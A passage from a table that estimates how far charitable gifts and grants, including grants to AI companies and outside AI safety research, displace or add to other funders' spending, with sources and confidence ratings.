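| Gift to a group that another large donor already funds; that donor | GiveWell's practice | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.1 to 0.5 in the first year, 0 to 0.3 over three | low |
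| Gift to a group that the large donor has declined, not assessed or funds only up to a limit; that donor | Coefficient Giving's account of its grantees | −0.5 to 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.1 | low |
| Grant paid to a leading AI company; the company's own money | Czech and Italian subsidies | 0.7 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | moderate |
| Safety research outside the companies; the companies' own safety spending | Arora and colleagues' study of public science | not applicable | −0.5 to 0.5 | low |
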